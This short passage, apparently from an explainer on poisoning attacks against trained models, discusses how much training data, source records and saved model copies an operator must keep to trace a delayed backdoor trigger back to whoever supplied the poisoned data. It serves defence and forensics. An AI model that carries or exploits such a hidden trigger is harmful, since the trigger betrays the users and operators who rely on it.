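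The operator has to decide what to keep before knowing about any attack. Tracing a trigger dated a year ahead, like Kaspersky's, would require the year-old training set, its source records and, for UTrace, the saved copies of the model. A company that trains on two weeks of mail and then deletes it could replace a poisoned model quickly, but it could not trace an older attack to whoever supplied the poisoned data.
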